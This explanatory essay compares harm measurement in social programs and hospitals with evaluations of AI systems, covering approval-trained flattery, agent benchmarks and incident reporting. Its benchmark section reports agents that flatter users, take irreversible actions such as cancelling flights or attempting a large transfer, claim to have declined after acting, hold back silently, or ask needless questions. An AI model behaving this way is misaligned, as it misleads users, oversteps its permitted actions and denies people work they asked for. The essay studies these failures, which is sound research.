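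Labelling is another possibility. A boy who receives years of help may conclude that something is wrong with him, and a debriefed accident victim who has just heard a list of symptoms may start to look for them. McCord also suggested that the Cambridge boys came to depend on help that then stopped, or that the program raised hopes that were later disappointed. When she tested her explanations against the questionnaires, she found support only for disappointed hopes, because treated men were more often dissatisfied with their jobs and marriages. This is weak evidence, since the treated men also had less prestigious jobs, which would make them less satisfied whatever they had once hoped for.

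A program can also do harm by displacing something better. Most of the Tennessee children who did not get a place stayed at home with a parent or relative, which may have been better for four-year-olds than a classroom where many children shared one teacher. Similarly, a debriefing session might replace a conversation with a friend. Displacement fits the Tennessee results well, but Durkin and colleagues could not test it because they did not measure the quality of care at home.

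### Satisfaction as a misleading signal

The people involved in these programs usually approved of them, though the programs had little else in common. Like the doctors, these people had no comparison group to judge by. Most delinquent boys commit fewer crimes as they get older, most accident victims recover, and four-year-olds learn their letters, so a participant who improves tends to credit the program.

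Participants' gratitude also depends on how the helper treated them. In an Australian trial of debriefing after cesarean and other operative births, 94% of the women who received it called it helpful. Six months later, they were no less depressed than women who had not, and on some measures they seemed slightly worse off. Their approval probably reflected how kindly the midwives had listened, but it did not show whether listening had prevented depression.

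Professionals made the same mistake. Gottfredson evaluated a program of counseling and tutoring in seven schools in Charleston, South Carolina, where specialists saw each student about twice a month. Between 62% and 94% of teachers, depending on the school, agreed that the overall program had improved discipline. Yet in six of the seven schools, the students randomly chosen for individual help scored higher on measures of problem behavior than the controls did. The teachers were partly right, because the chosen students were more likely to move up a grade, and the program's wider effort to change the schools did seem to improve behavior.

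People also like programs that work, so satisfaction is not a sign of harm. In Cambridge, the favorable answers came from about 75 men, or 30% of those treated, and the men in the control group could not say how much they had missed. Satisfaction revealed almost nothing about the program's effect, and it misled people because they treated it as proof that the program worked. McCord's *Cures that harm* (2003) argued that social programs, like drugs, should be tested for safety as well as effectiveness.

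### Training AI systems on approval

AI developers use approval to train their models as well as to measure success. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score well with the second. Some developers also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users' ordinary conversations.

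Training a model on approval could make the problem worse than it was in Cambridge, where nobody used the men's praise to reshape the counseling. Such training pushes a model toward whatever people reward, including flattery, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Gottfredson observed something similar in the after-school programs, where the most effective group leaders responded warmly even when students spoke approvingly of breaking rules. Where leaders did this, students ended up more likely than the controls to believe that illegal and risky behavior was common and acceptable. A chatbot that praises whatever its user proposes could have the same effect, even without peers present.

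Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot on people who have just lost their jobs. Both sympathize, but the first also agrees that the employer was unfair, while the second also asks whom they have contacted about work. 90% of users approve of the first version and 80% approve of the second. If the company judges by approval, it will release the first version and may train its next model to be more like it, even though the ratings don't measure whether users find jobs sooner.

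For many tasks, though, approval is much better evidence than it was in Cambridge. A programmer can run the code an AI system has written, and a traveler soon learns whether a train it suggested exists. People who compare two answers side by side also have an alternative to judge against, which the Cambridge men never had. But they can't compare what would happen to them after following each answer. The comparison with social programs is therefore strongest where the result comes late and has many causes, as with advice about health, education or relationships.

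The social trials show that harm can go unnoticed when people measure only approval. They are not evidence that seeking approval causes harm, because nobody trained the counselors to maximize it, and the prison visits did damage without any attempt to be pleasant.

A company could copy Cabot's method by randomly assigning consenting users to different versions of its model and asking them months later about their work, health or grades. But developers replace their models every few months, so a result that takes two years to appear will apply to a model nobody uses any more. The result would still be useful if the harm came from something later models share, such as a tendency to agree with the user.

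## Controlled tests of AI systems that act too much or too little

Simulated tests give results much sooner than trials that follow users for months or years. Researchers can give the same case to twenty models in a day and compare the answers with a standard they set beforehand. Several recent tests measure whether AI systems act too much or too little, and their results seem to conflict. Models that gave medical advice mostly left out things they should have recommended, while models that used software tools often went ahead when they should have stopped.

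### Omissions in medical advice

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians altered details that might identify a patient. They also picked ten variations of each case, such as an extra item of medical history, that should not change the right advice. Together with the original cases, these made 1,100 tasks. The researchers first published the paper in December 2025, and the revised version compares 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer.

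To score the answers, the researchers had eight language models propose good and bad actions for each case, then condensed the proposals into 4,249 options. Three physicians rated every option from 1 to 9.

| Rating | Meaning | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| **7, 8 or 9** | The doctor should do it | Leaving it out (mild, moderate or severe) |
| **4 to 6** | Uncertain | Nothing |
| **3, 2 or 1** | The doctor should not do it | Recommending it (mild, moderate or severe) |

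For a simple urinary infection, leaving out the standard antibiotic would be an error of omission, and prescribing opioids would be an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Another language model compares each answer with the list, and its judgments matched those of physicians about as closely as the physicians' judgments matched one another.

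The overall score combines precision (P), the share of a model's listed recommendations that the experts approved, with recall (R), the share of approved actions that the model recommended. The score is 2PR/(P + R), so a model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.64. Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because small changes to them barely altered the ranking of the models, so the weights don't measure how much worse severe harm is.

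Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error with the potential for severe harm. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Recommending nothing would have had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model's. That baseline is easy to beat, however, because these patients' doctors were already worried enough to consult a specialist.

Some of the omissions may not be real failures. The grader often marked advice as missing when a model had implied it without stating it. Many omissions also concerned counseling or follow-up, which a model might treat as outside the scope of a narrow question. General-purpose models did better when the prompt asked for a complete answer.

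The method also probably undercounts errors of commission. A harmful recommendation that matches nothing on the list does not affect the score. The physicians ignored cost, and many wasteful actions fell in the uncertain range, where they count as harmless. A model that ordered a needless scan for every patient might therefore score as nearly harmless. NOHARM is good evidence that models leave out important advice, but much weaker evidence that they don't overtreat.

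Wu and colleagues also had models review one another's advice. The score rose by 2.6 percentage points more when a model reviewed a different model's work than when it reviewed its own, as we would expect if copies of one model share their mistakes. The strength of the final reviewer mattered more than whether it was a different model.

### Doctors with access to the model

Wu and colleagues then ran a randomized crossover trial in which 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers scored the 606 plans the same way as the models' answers.

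Doctors scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI. Many barely used it, and those who did use it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. Doctors often left out good advice the model had given them, and they still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and the model as they had used it, so each must have contributed things the other missed. Sánchez described a similar result for GPT-4, in which doctors apparently ignored the model's correct diagnoses.

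The score rewards completeness, which may be unfair to doctors. A doctor who would tell a patient to come back if the fever returns may not bother to write that down for a researcher. The gap between doctors who used AI and those who didn't was larger than the gap between the assigned conditions, but it is weaker evidence because the doctors who chose to use AI may have differed in skill or had different cases.

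### Agents that go ahead when they should stop

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, studied whether models call a software tool when they have no good reason to. For example, a user asks for a song on Spotify without naming the song or the device, and the model calls the music tool instead of asking for these details. Six small open models, with one to nine billion parameters, were right on 92% to 99% of requests that needed a tool but only 2% to 42% of those that did not.

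To look for a cause inside the models, Shi and colleagues used a second network to break each model's internal activity into features. They picked out one group of features that tended to precede a tool call and another that tended to precede a question. Let m be the average strength of the first group minus that of the second. They modeled the probability of a call as σ(βm + β₀), where σ turns any number into a probability and σ(0) is one half. If β₀ were zero, a model would call the tool half the time when the two groups were equally strong. β₀ was positive in all six models, so each would call the tool more than half the time in that case, and Qwen3.5-4B would call it about 89% of the time.

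When the researchers cancelled this offset, overall accuracy rose in four of the six models, which supports their explanation for those four. Cancelling it did not work for the two Gemma models, which had the worst restraint to begin with. The models tested are also far smaller than those most people use, and the test covered single requests rather than long tasks.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 larger models on longer tasks in simulated software environments. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks. In one version the agent should do the job, and in the other a single change means it should refuse or ask. For instance, an agent might be asked to summarize the approved 2024 draft of a policy when the official registry lists the 2025 version as the approved one. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses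 scores zero.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and 59.1% of those they should have declined. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was better at declining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). The agents refused flawed versions at nearly the same rate whether the task would change something (about 63%) or only required a report (about 62%).

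The worst failures were irreversible. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. In 2.6% of the flawed tasks, the agent took the action and then told the user it had declined.

But the 59.1% figure makes the agents look more reckless than they were. In about 18% of flawed tasks, the agent held back without saying so, which Liu and colleagues counted as a failure because the user learned nothing. The agents went ahead in about 22%. They also failed at about 19% of the tasks they should have done, so by this measure they did too much roughly as often as too little.

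When a flaw became apparent only during the task, 74% of failures happened after the agent had seen the warning sign. In Merton's terms, these agents failed mostly through error rather than ignorance.

### Needless questions and a preference for inaction

The tendency to go ahead is not universal. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave four models 4,320 problems about choosing apartments, scheduling meetings, allocating objects and matching people. Suppose some friends want to rent an apartment, and one has not said whether she prefers a garden or a balcony. If the same apartment is best either way, the model should choose it without asking. If the best apartment depends on her preference, the model should ask her. If no apartment meets all the group's requirements, the model should propose relaxing one of them.

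Li and colleagues report that models struggle to recognize when intervention is unnecessary, where "intervention" means asking a question or proposing a change to the requirements. The models were therefore too hesitant rather than too eager. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 321 errors, 303 of them on problems where it should have just acted. It was wrong on about 14% of those problems and less than 1% of the rest. For Claude-5-Sonnet, the figures were about 22% and 4%.

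Much of this hesitation may come from the wording of the prompt. GPT-6 Astra got both problems right in 77% of a separate set of 540 pairs. The rate rose to 98% when Li and colleagues spelled out what an answer should contain.

Models may also favor leaving things as they are when they answer moral questions. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models' answers to dilemmas from psychology experiments with people's answers. Most people have some omission bias, meaning they judge harm from acting more harshly than the same harm from not acting. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but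 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. Asking whether it was wrong to do something, and then whether it was wrong not to, shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7. This tendency to say "no" may explain part of the models' apparent preference for inaction, since answering "no" to "Do you quit your job?" also leaves things as they are.

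Oh and Demberg (2025) give another reason for caution in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. They found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral judgments, and concluded that earlier findings of this kind do not hold up. They criticized earlier studies, and PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that Cheung and colleagues saw the same patterns across models, prompting methods and types of dilemma. Still, the models Cheung and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now old, and advising someone in a dilemma is quite different from running a command.

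### Instructions that overshoot

An obvious remedy for an AI agent that acts too much is to tell it to be more careful. Atkinson (2026), in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, tried this with GPT-4o as an adviser to university students. Using past records of 800 students, he asked which ones needed help on day 56 of a course. By his standard, 70.1% needed none, but GPT-4o recommended action for 73%, so at least 43% of all the students would have received help they did not need.

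That figure is weak evidence. Atkinson is the only author, he works at a company called Verificate, and the study promotes his own alternative to language models. GPT-4o dates from 2024. Most importantly, his standard was a rule that used the students' final results, which nobody could have known on day 56. If a student seemed about to drop out on day 56 but later passed, the rule might count her as needing no help, although any sensible adviser would have called her.

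Atkinson found that a prompt written to prevent unnecessary help made the system help too little. Shi and colleagues independently found much the same thing when they told their models to ask before acting if a request lacked necessary details. In one model, Ministral-3-8B, correct restraint rose from 42% to 87%, but correct tool use fell from 92% to 36%, and overall accuracy dropped by ten points. Doctors overcorrected in a similar way when they restricted oxygen for premature babies.

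Atkinson's conclusion that only training on examples of correct decisions gives stable results is too strong. In the other five models that Shi and colleagues tested, the same instruction slightly improved overall accuracy. Spelling out the required answer also helped GPT-6 Astra with both halves of Li's pairs, so a prompt can improve a model's judgment as well as change how cautious it is.

### Why the results do not contradict one another

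The tests differ in what they count as acting and in when they reward it.

| Test | What counts as acting | When restraint is correct | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wu and colleagues** | Recommending a test, treatment or follow-up | Experts think the action would do harm | Leaving something out |
| **Shi and colleagues** | Calling a tool | No tool call is needed, or details are missing | Calling the tool anyway |
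| **Liu and colleagues** | Completing the task | The request, the tools or the situation has a flaw | Going ahead, or stopping without a word |
| **Li and colleagues** | Choosing without asking | No single choice suits every possibility | Asking needlessly |
| **Cheung and colleagues** | Changing course | No agreed answer | Leaving things as they are |

A model should ask the user about the incomplete Spotify request, but asking is an error when one apartment suits everybody. In NOHARM, a model that only asked for more information would presumably lose credit for every action it had not yet recommended. NOHARM's cases usually called for some action, because they involved patients whose doctors had sought advice. The benchmark in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), by contrast, includes software faults that someone has already fixed, where the agent should leave the code alone.

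How harmful each kind of error is also matters. Let p be the probability that an action is needed, O the harm of omitting it when needed, and C the harm of taking it when not. Acting is better when pO > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(C + O). If a missed infection is 24 times as bad as a needless blood test, a doctor should order the test whenever the chance of infection is above 4%. If a wrong bank transfer is 24 times as bad as a delayed one, an agent should be more than 96% sure before it sends the money. A model that acted whenever it was more than 50% sure would order too few tests and send too many transfers.

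Nobody has therefore shown that AI systems in general are biased toward acting, as doctors are toward intervening, or toward not acting. A developer could also raise a model's score on a test that penalizes only one kind of error just by making the model act more or less readily. Tests with matched pairs are better because they penalize both kinds, but they usually weight the two equally, while in real decisions one is usually worse.

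### Harm outside the simulation

No patient followed the advice in NOHARM. Its percentages describe what might happen if a doctor carried out each plan as written, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of real harm. In practice, a pharmacist might catch a dangerous prescription, or a patient given incomplete treatment might come back the next week. But a tired doctor might accept a plan that would have been questioned by the physicians in the trial, who knew researchers would score their work.

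The mix of cases is also artificial. Half of the tasks in *AgentAbstain* have a flaw, but in an ordinary office only one request in a thousand might. At that rate, an agent that wrongly stopped on 5% of sound requests would interrupt its users about 50 times for every flawed request, and they might well turn the safeguard off.

A simulation also contains only the dangers its designers put in it. To reproduce the accident with the deleted backups, they would have to think of including the auditing system and running the simulation for three weeks. If they had thought of that, the company probably could have too. These tests can measure how agents handle foreseeable harm, but an agent that passes all of them may still cause harm nobody foresaw.

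Medical tests are also limited because they score models against what experts currently believe. If heart specialists had written the NOHARM ratings in 1988, they might well have given an 8 or a 9 to suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack. A model would then have scored well for recommending flecainide and been marked down for an error of omission if it left the drug out.

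## Counting medical errors and AI accidents

To measure how often helpers do harm outside simulations, researchers have to count real injuries. They have tried to do this in hospitals since the 1970s. Counting is difficult because hospital patients are already ill, so when one gets worse, someone has to judge whether the disease or the treatment caused the decline.

### How researchers review records

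The Harvard Medical Practice Study, the source of the earlier cases of the stroke and the missed colon cancer, set the pattern for many later studies. For *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (1991), Brennan, Leape and colleagues chose 51 New York State hospitals at random and sampled 31,429 records of patients discharged in 1984.

Nurses and records analysts screened the records for signs of injury, such as an unplanned return to the operating room, and flagged about a quarter of them. Two physicians then independently read each flagged record and rated, on a six-point scale, how confident they were that medical care had caused an injury. An injury counted as an adverse event if their average rating was at least 4 and the injury had prolonged the patient's stay or left the patient disabled at discharge.

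By this standard, 3.7% of hospital stays involved an adverse event, and 1.0% involved one due to negligence. More than half of the injured patients recovered within a month, but 13.6% of the adverse events led to death.

To check the physicians' judgments, a second team reviewed 318 flagged records again.

| Number of records judged to show | One review | The other review | Both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
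| **An adverse event** | 48 | 56 | 35 |
| **Negligence** | 13 | 16 | 4 |

The two reviews agreed about negligence in 93% of records, but they would have agreed in 91% by chance, because both found no negligence in nearly every record. Researchers correct for chance agreement with a statistic called kappa, (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.61 for adverse events and 0.24 for negligence.

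The two teams' totals were much closer than their individual judgments. This is better evidence that the overall rates are repeatable than that they are accurate, although Brennan and colleagues take it as a sign of accuracy. Two teams with the same training could make the same mistake, and both would probably miss the kind of harm that CAST exposed because they would attribute it to the patient's heart disease.

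### The arithmetic behind 98,000 deaths

The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) made medical error a national issue in the United States by estimating that such errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. The upper figure is calculated from four numbers.

| Step | Figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions to American hospitals in 1997 | 33.6 million | 33,600,000 |
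| Share with an adverse event | 3.7% | 1,243,200 |
| Share of adverse events that were fatal | 13.6% | about 169,100 |
| Share of adverse events that were preventable | 58% | about 98,100 |

The number of admissions is national, but the other three figures come from the New York study. A similar study in Colorado and Utah found that just 6.6% of adverse events were fatal. The same calculation with the Colorado and Utah figures gives about 34,000 deaths, so the Institute's lower estimate of 44,000 must involve some further adjustment.

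The 58% figure is the weakest. It comes from a companion paper by Leape, Brennan and Laird (1991), who described it as the share of adverse events with "errors in management". But a patient whose care included an error might have been injured anyway. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* (2000), which checked the Institute's sources, found good support for its adverse-event rates but less clear support for the claim that about half were preventable.

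The 58% figure also describes all adverse events, most of which were minor, but the calculation applies it to fatal ones. This may make the estimate too low, because fatal injuries may have been preventable more often than others. Reviewers blamed negligence for 51% of the deaths but only 28% of adverse events overall.

The count of deaths also doesn't show how much life each patient lost, because the reviewers did not estimate it. Brennan and colleagues give the example of a comatose patient with advanced lung cancer, on a ventilator, whose lung collapsed when staff inserted a catheter. He might have had only hours or days to live, but his death counted as one from an adverse event.

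### The claim that error is the third leading cause of death

Later estimates were much higher. James combined four studies to estimate that preventable harm in hospitals caused at least 210,000 deaths a year, and argued that the true figure was over 400,000. In *Medical error*, Makary and Daniel (2016) estimated 251,454 deaths a year, which would make error the third leading cause of death in the United States. They averaged death rates from earlier studies and applied the result to all hospital admissions in 2013. They thought their estimate was too low because it left out deaths outside hospitals and unrecorded errors.

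About 715,000 Americans die in hospitals each year, according to Science-Based Medicine, so Makary and Daniel's estimate implies that error causes more than a third of those deaths. In *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2017) object that Makary and Daniel combined rates from earlier studies without following the guidelines for such work. Shojania told Healthy Debate (2019) that other studies suggested 15,000 to 35,000 deaths from error a year.

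The earlier studies also contained too few deaths to support a reliable national estimate. One of them, by Landrigan and colleagues, covered 2,341 admissions in North Carolina. Rheumatology Republic's *No, medical errors aren’t 3rd top cause of US deaths* points out that this study reported nine deaths from preventable harm, while Makary and Daniel's table lists 14. Scaled to 33.6 million admissions, nine deaths would correspond to about 129,000 a year and 14 to about 201,000. Even if nine is correct, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 60,000 to 245,000.

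The dispute is also about what "preventable" means. In a 2001 study by Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer, physicians reviewed 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals. The physicians often disagreed, and the share of deaths they attributed to poor care depended heavily on the question they were asked.

| What the reviewers had to judge | Share of deaths | Equivalent among 715,000 hospital deaths |
|---|---|---|
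| Better care might possibly have prevented the death | 22.7% | about 162,000 |
| Better care would probably or definitely have prevented it | 6.0% | about 43,000 |
| With the best care, the patient would have lived at least three more months in good mental condition | 0.5% | about 3,600 |

The last estimate also adjusts for variation in reviewers' ratings. A sample of 111 deaths is far too small for a national estimate, so the right-hand column only illustrates how much the definition matters. A larger analysis by Rodwin and colleagues (2020) pooled eight studies and found that 3.1% of hospital deaths were preventable, or about 22,000 a year in the United States. At most about 7,000 of those patients would otherwise have been expected to live longer than three months.

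Some researchers still defend the higher figures. Kavanagh and colleagues estimate about 200,000 deaths a year, as Medical Xpress (2017) reports, and argue that hospitals should have to show that their care is safe. They also ask whether the public would tolerate such a record from airlines. It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on hospitals, but the comparison with airlines is poor because hospital patients, unlike most airline passengers, may already be dying when they arrive.

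The evidence favors tens of thousands of preventable deaths a year over the inflated estimates of hundreds of thousands. But deaths are only a small part of the harm. James estimates that serious harm is 10 to 20 times as common as lethal harm.

### Current rates and the trend

*The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates and colleagues, 2023), the most thorough recent count, found adverse events to be much more common than the Harvard study had. It reviewed 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Patients suffered at least one adverse event in 23.6% of admissions and a preventable one in 6.8%. The preventable rate is close to the 6% reported for preventable harm in a review of 70 studies, which KevinMD's *Medical error is not the third leading cause of death* (2020) describes.

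Bates and colleagues counted milder injuries and had electronic records to search, so the sixfold difference between the 1984 and 2018 figures does not mean that care became six times as dangerous. The Institute of Medicine describes other studies whose results depended just as heavily on what the researchers counted and where they looked.

| Patients | What counted | Sources | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
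| **New York hospitals, 1984** | Injury that prolonged the stay or left a disability | Records | 3.7% |
| **One general medical service** | Any illness resulting from tests, treatment or other harmful events in care | Records and other sources, such as staff reports | 36% |
| **Three units of a teaching hospital** | An inappropriate decision when a better one was available | Records and other sources, such as staff reports | 45.8% |

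Even studies that followed the Harvard method found adverse event rates from 2.9% to 16.6%, according to *Incidence and preventability of adverse events in adult patients*. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* (De Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues, 2008) gives a median of 9.2% across eight studies. These differences could reflect the quality of care or the way researchers counted. *Design of a retrospective patient record study*, the plan for a Dutch review, concludes that results from other countries cannot provide a valid estimate for Dutch hospitals.

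A trend is easier to measure, because researchers can keep the method the same. Landrigan and colleagues (2010) found about 25 harms per 100 admissions in ten North Carolina hospitals between 2002 and 2007, with no significant improvement. Eldridge and colleagues (2022) tracked 21 kinds of adverse event across the United States from 2010 to 2019 and found large declines in several groups of patients. Among heart attack patients, for example, adverse events fell from 218 to 139 per 1,000 discharges.

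Both could be right, because they cover different years. Hospitals may also have made the most progress on the kinds of harm they were already tracking. A list of 21 events, unlike a review of whole records, would miss a new kind of harm that replaces an old one.

### Why incident reports do not give a rate

Hospitals also ask staff to report accidents, which is much cheaper than reviewing records, but most accidents go unreported. In one study the Institute of Medicine cites, staff had reported only three of 54 injuries from drugs. In another, researchers used computer records to find 731 such injuries, and staff had reported 92.

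Reports can still show what kinds of accident occur. In Australia, 324 general practitioners who volunteered for a reporting scheme described 805 incidents, 76% of which were preventable. But nobody knew how many patients had been at risk, so 805 incidents could be evidence of dangerous care or of very safe care.

Public databases of AI incidents have the same limitation, and most of their entries come from the press. Journalists are more likely to cover a chatbot that insults a student than an agent that deletes a company's old backups, even if such deletions are much more common.

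*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three of these databases and found 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. It then compared incidents with what companies had told investors. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Of the incidents, 1,901 involved a company with suitable filings from before and after the incident.

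In half of those incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either beforehand or in its next filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. For 67% of system failures, such as false information or security flaws, their filings covered the type of risk involved, but they did so for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. We would expect this from documents written for investors, since harm to the public often costs the company nothing.

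The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in the company's filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But most companies left the relevant warning unchanged after an incident or revised it only in general terms, so the drop may largely reflect broader warnings. The analysis also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

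The 1,901 incidents are counted from press reports, so they can't show whether AI is becoming safer. The quarterly count rose from about 50 in 2021 to about 95 in the first half of 2026. If people used AI ten times as much in 2026 as in 2021, reported incidents per use fell sharply. But if journalists had also stopped reporting routine failures, the true rate might have risen.

### What counts as one incident

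AI incident databases differ in what they count (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). The AI Incident Database includes alleged harm and events that nearly caused harm, whereas the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an incident as requiring actual harm.

Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm when one model harms many people. Allmendinger and colleagues count each harmful event or continuing episode once. Under that rule, a faulty update that makes 40,000 copies of an agent pay the wrong supplier counts as one incident, the same as a single rude reply from a chatbot, so the count hides correlated errors.

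Near misses are even harder to find. Industries with mature safety systems routinely record them, but Sidhu and colleagues report that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Automatic monitoring also leaves gaps. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### What to record about an agent's accident

A press report can establish that an agent deleted some files, but it seldom has enough detail to explain why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a list of the information investigators would need.

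| Kind of information | What it includes | What it could settle in the storage accident |
|---|---|---|
| **Activity logs** | Instructions, reasoning, actions and times | Whether the agent saw any sign that the auditors used the backups |
| **System records** | The exact model version, its settings and recent changes | Whether an update had made the agent readier to delete files |
| **Tool records** | What each tool could do, what it returned and any errors | Whether the agent could have checked the auditing system |

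They divide an agent's errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action, much like the four points at which Merton thought errors could occur. Logs help distinguish these failures. An agent that never opened the file mentioning the auditors failed at observation, while one that read the file but missed its significance failed at understanding.

Because logs can contain private information, Ezell and colleagues suggest putting edited versions in the incident report and keeping the full logs for investigators. It is difficult to decide how long to keep them. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default. In the storage accident, the auditors discovered the loss after three weeks. If they had taken five, a company with the same policy would already have deleted the evidence.

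Ezell and colleagues also suggest keeping logs longer where accidents are more likely or could be more serious. That makes sense for investigating accidents but not for calculating an accident rate, which also requires records of tasks where nothing went wrong.

### Which reporting duties are in force

Lawmakers have begun to require reports of the most serious AI incidents. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems the Act classifies as high-risk, and a separate provision covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models, known as frontier models.

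| Law | What developers or providers must report | Deadline | In force in October 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Not in practice |
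| **EU AI Act, models with systemic risk** | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Yes, since August 2025 |
| **California's SB 53** | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes, since January 2026 |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | The same kinds of incident as in California | Set by the Act | No, from January 2027 |

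The EU has postponed the duties it set for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) gives the starting date for New York's law.

None of these laws would produce a count of ordinary accidents. The California and New York definitions cover catastrophe, theft, loss of control and deception, so they would exclude most harm done in good faith. If an agent lost a company's backups, the incident would not meet those definitions, and the loss would probably be too small to count as serious harm to property in the EU. Allmendinger and colleagues note that reports on high-risk systems in the EU go to the authorities rather than the public.

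Sidhu and colleagues describe a debate over whether companies should have to report every incident and near miss. Supporters point out that harms that look trivial individually may be severe in total, while opponents worry about the burden on companies and regulators. Sampling avoids some of this conflict, since a careful review of 5,000 tasks would give a better estimate of the rate of harm than 50,000 voluntary reports.

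### How to measure an AI harm rate

A harm rate needs a unit of exposure. Hospital researchers use admissions, and anesthetists count deaths per anesthetic. For an AI agent, the natural unit is the task, such as one request to free up disk space. A rate per user would make an agent look more dangerous if each person used it more, and a rate per command would make it look safer if it took more steps to do the same task.

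Reviewers would then need a random sample of tasks, including those nobody complained about. Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks a month. If reviewers read 5,000 chosen at random and find harm in 50, the estimated rate is 1%, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. But a disaster that happens once in 20,000 tasks would probably not appear in the sample.

The company could review a larger share of the dangerous tasks. Suppose 20,000 of the million tasks involve permanently deleting something. Reviewers read 2,000 of these and find harm in 8, then read 3,000 of the other tasks and find harm in 15. Each deletion task in the sample represents 10 tasks, and each of the others represents about 327. The estimated number of harmful tasks is therefore 8 × 10 + 15 × 327, or about 5,000, which is 0.5% of the total.

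Software could do the screening that nurses did in New York, flagging deletions, complaints and reversed payments for people to examine. Language models may help, since Allmendinger and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 and a human classified 100 incidents reported in the press almost identically, with a kappa of 0.92. But deciding whether an agent caused a loss is harder than classifying an accident that a journalist has already explained. A model could also make the same mistakes as the agent, so human reviewers should check some of the tasks it clears.

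The people who make the final judgments should not work for the developer, and they should not know whether a person or an agent did each task. Two of them should judge each case independently and report how often they disagree. They would also need to contact the people affected by a sample of tasks weeks or months later, because harm may not be apparent at first. On the night of the storage accident, the log would have recorded a successful import and plenty of free space.

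A harm rate means little without a comparison. The best design would randomly assign suitable tasks to AI agents or to people who normally do that work. Otherwise the company may give agents the easy tasks, which could lower their harm rate even if they are no safer than people. If people only supervise the agents, the fair comparison is between people working with agents and people working alone.

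Hospital reviews mostly lack such a comparison, as did the study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues.

Even a well-measured harm rate would leave out how many tasks AI agents complete. If staff do harm in 1% of 1,000 tasks a month, they cause 10 accidents. Agents that do harm in only 0.5% of tasks but complete 50,000 a month cause 250. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much good the extra 49,000 tasks do.

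AI accidents can also cluster in time. Suppose an agent does harm in 0.1% of its tasks for eleven months, and then a faulty update raises the rate to 4.9% for a month. If the number of tasks stays the same each month, the average for the year is 0.5%, but a company that measured only one month would most likely have found 0.1%. Hospitals have bad months too, but they do not replace all their doctors at once, as a company in effect does when it updates an agent. Companies would therefore need to measure the rate again after each major update, and to report the largest group of accidents with a single cause alongside the average.

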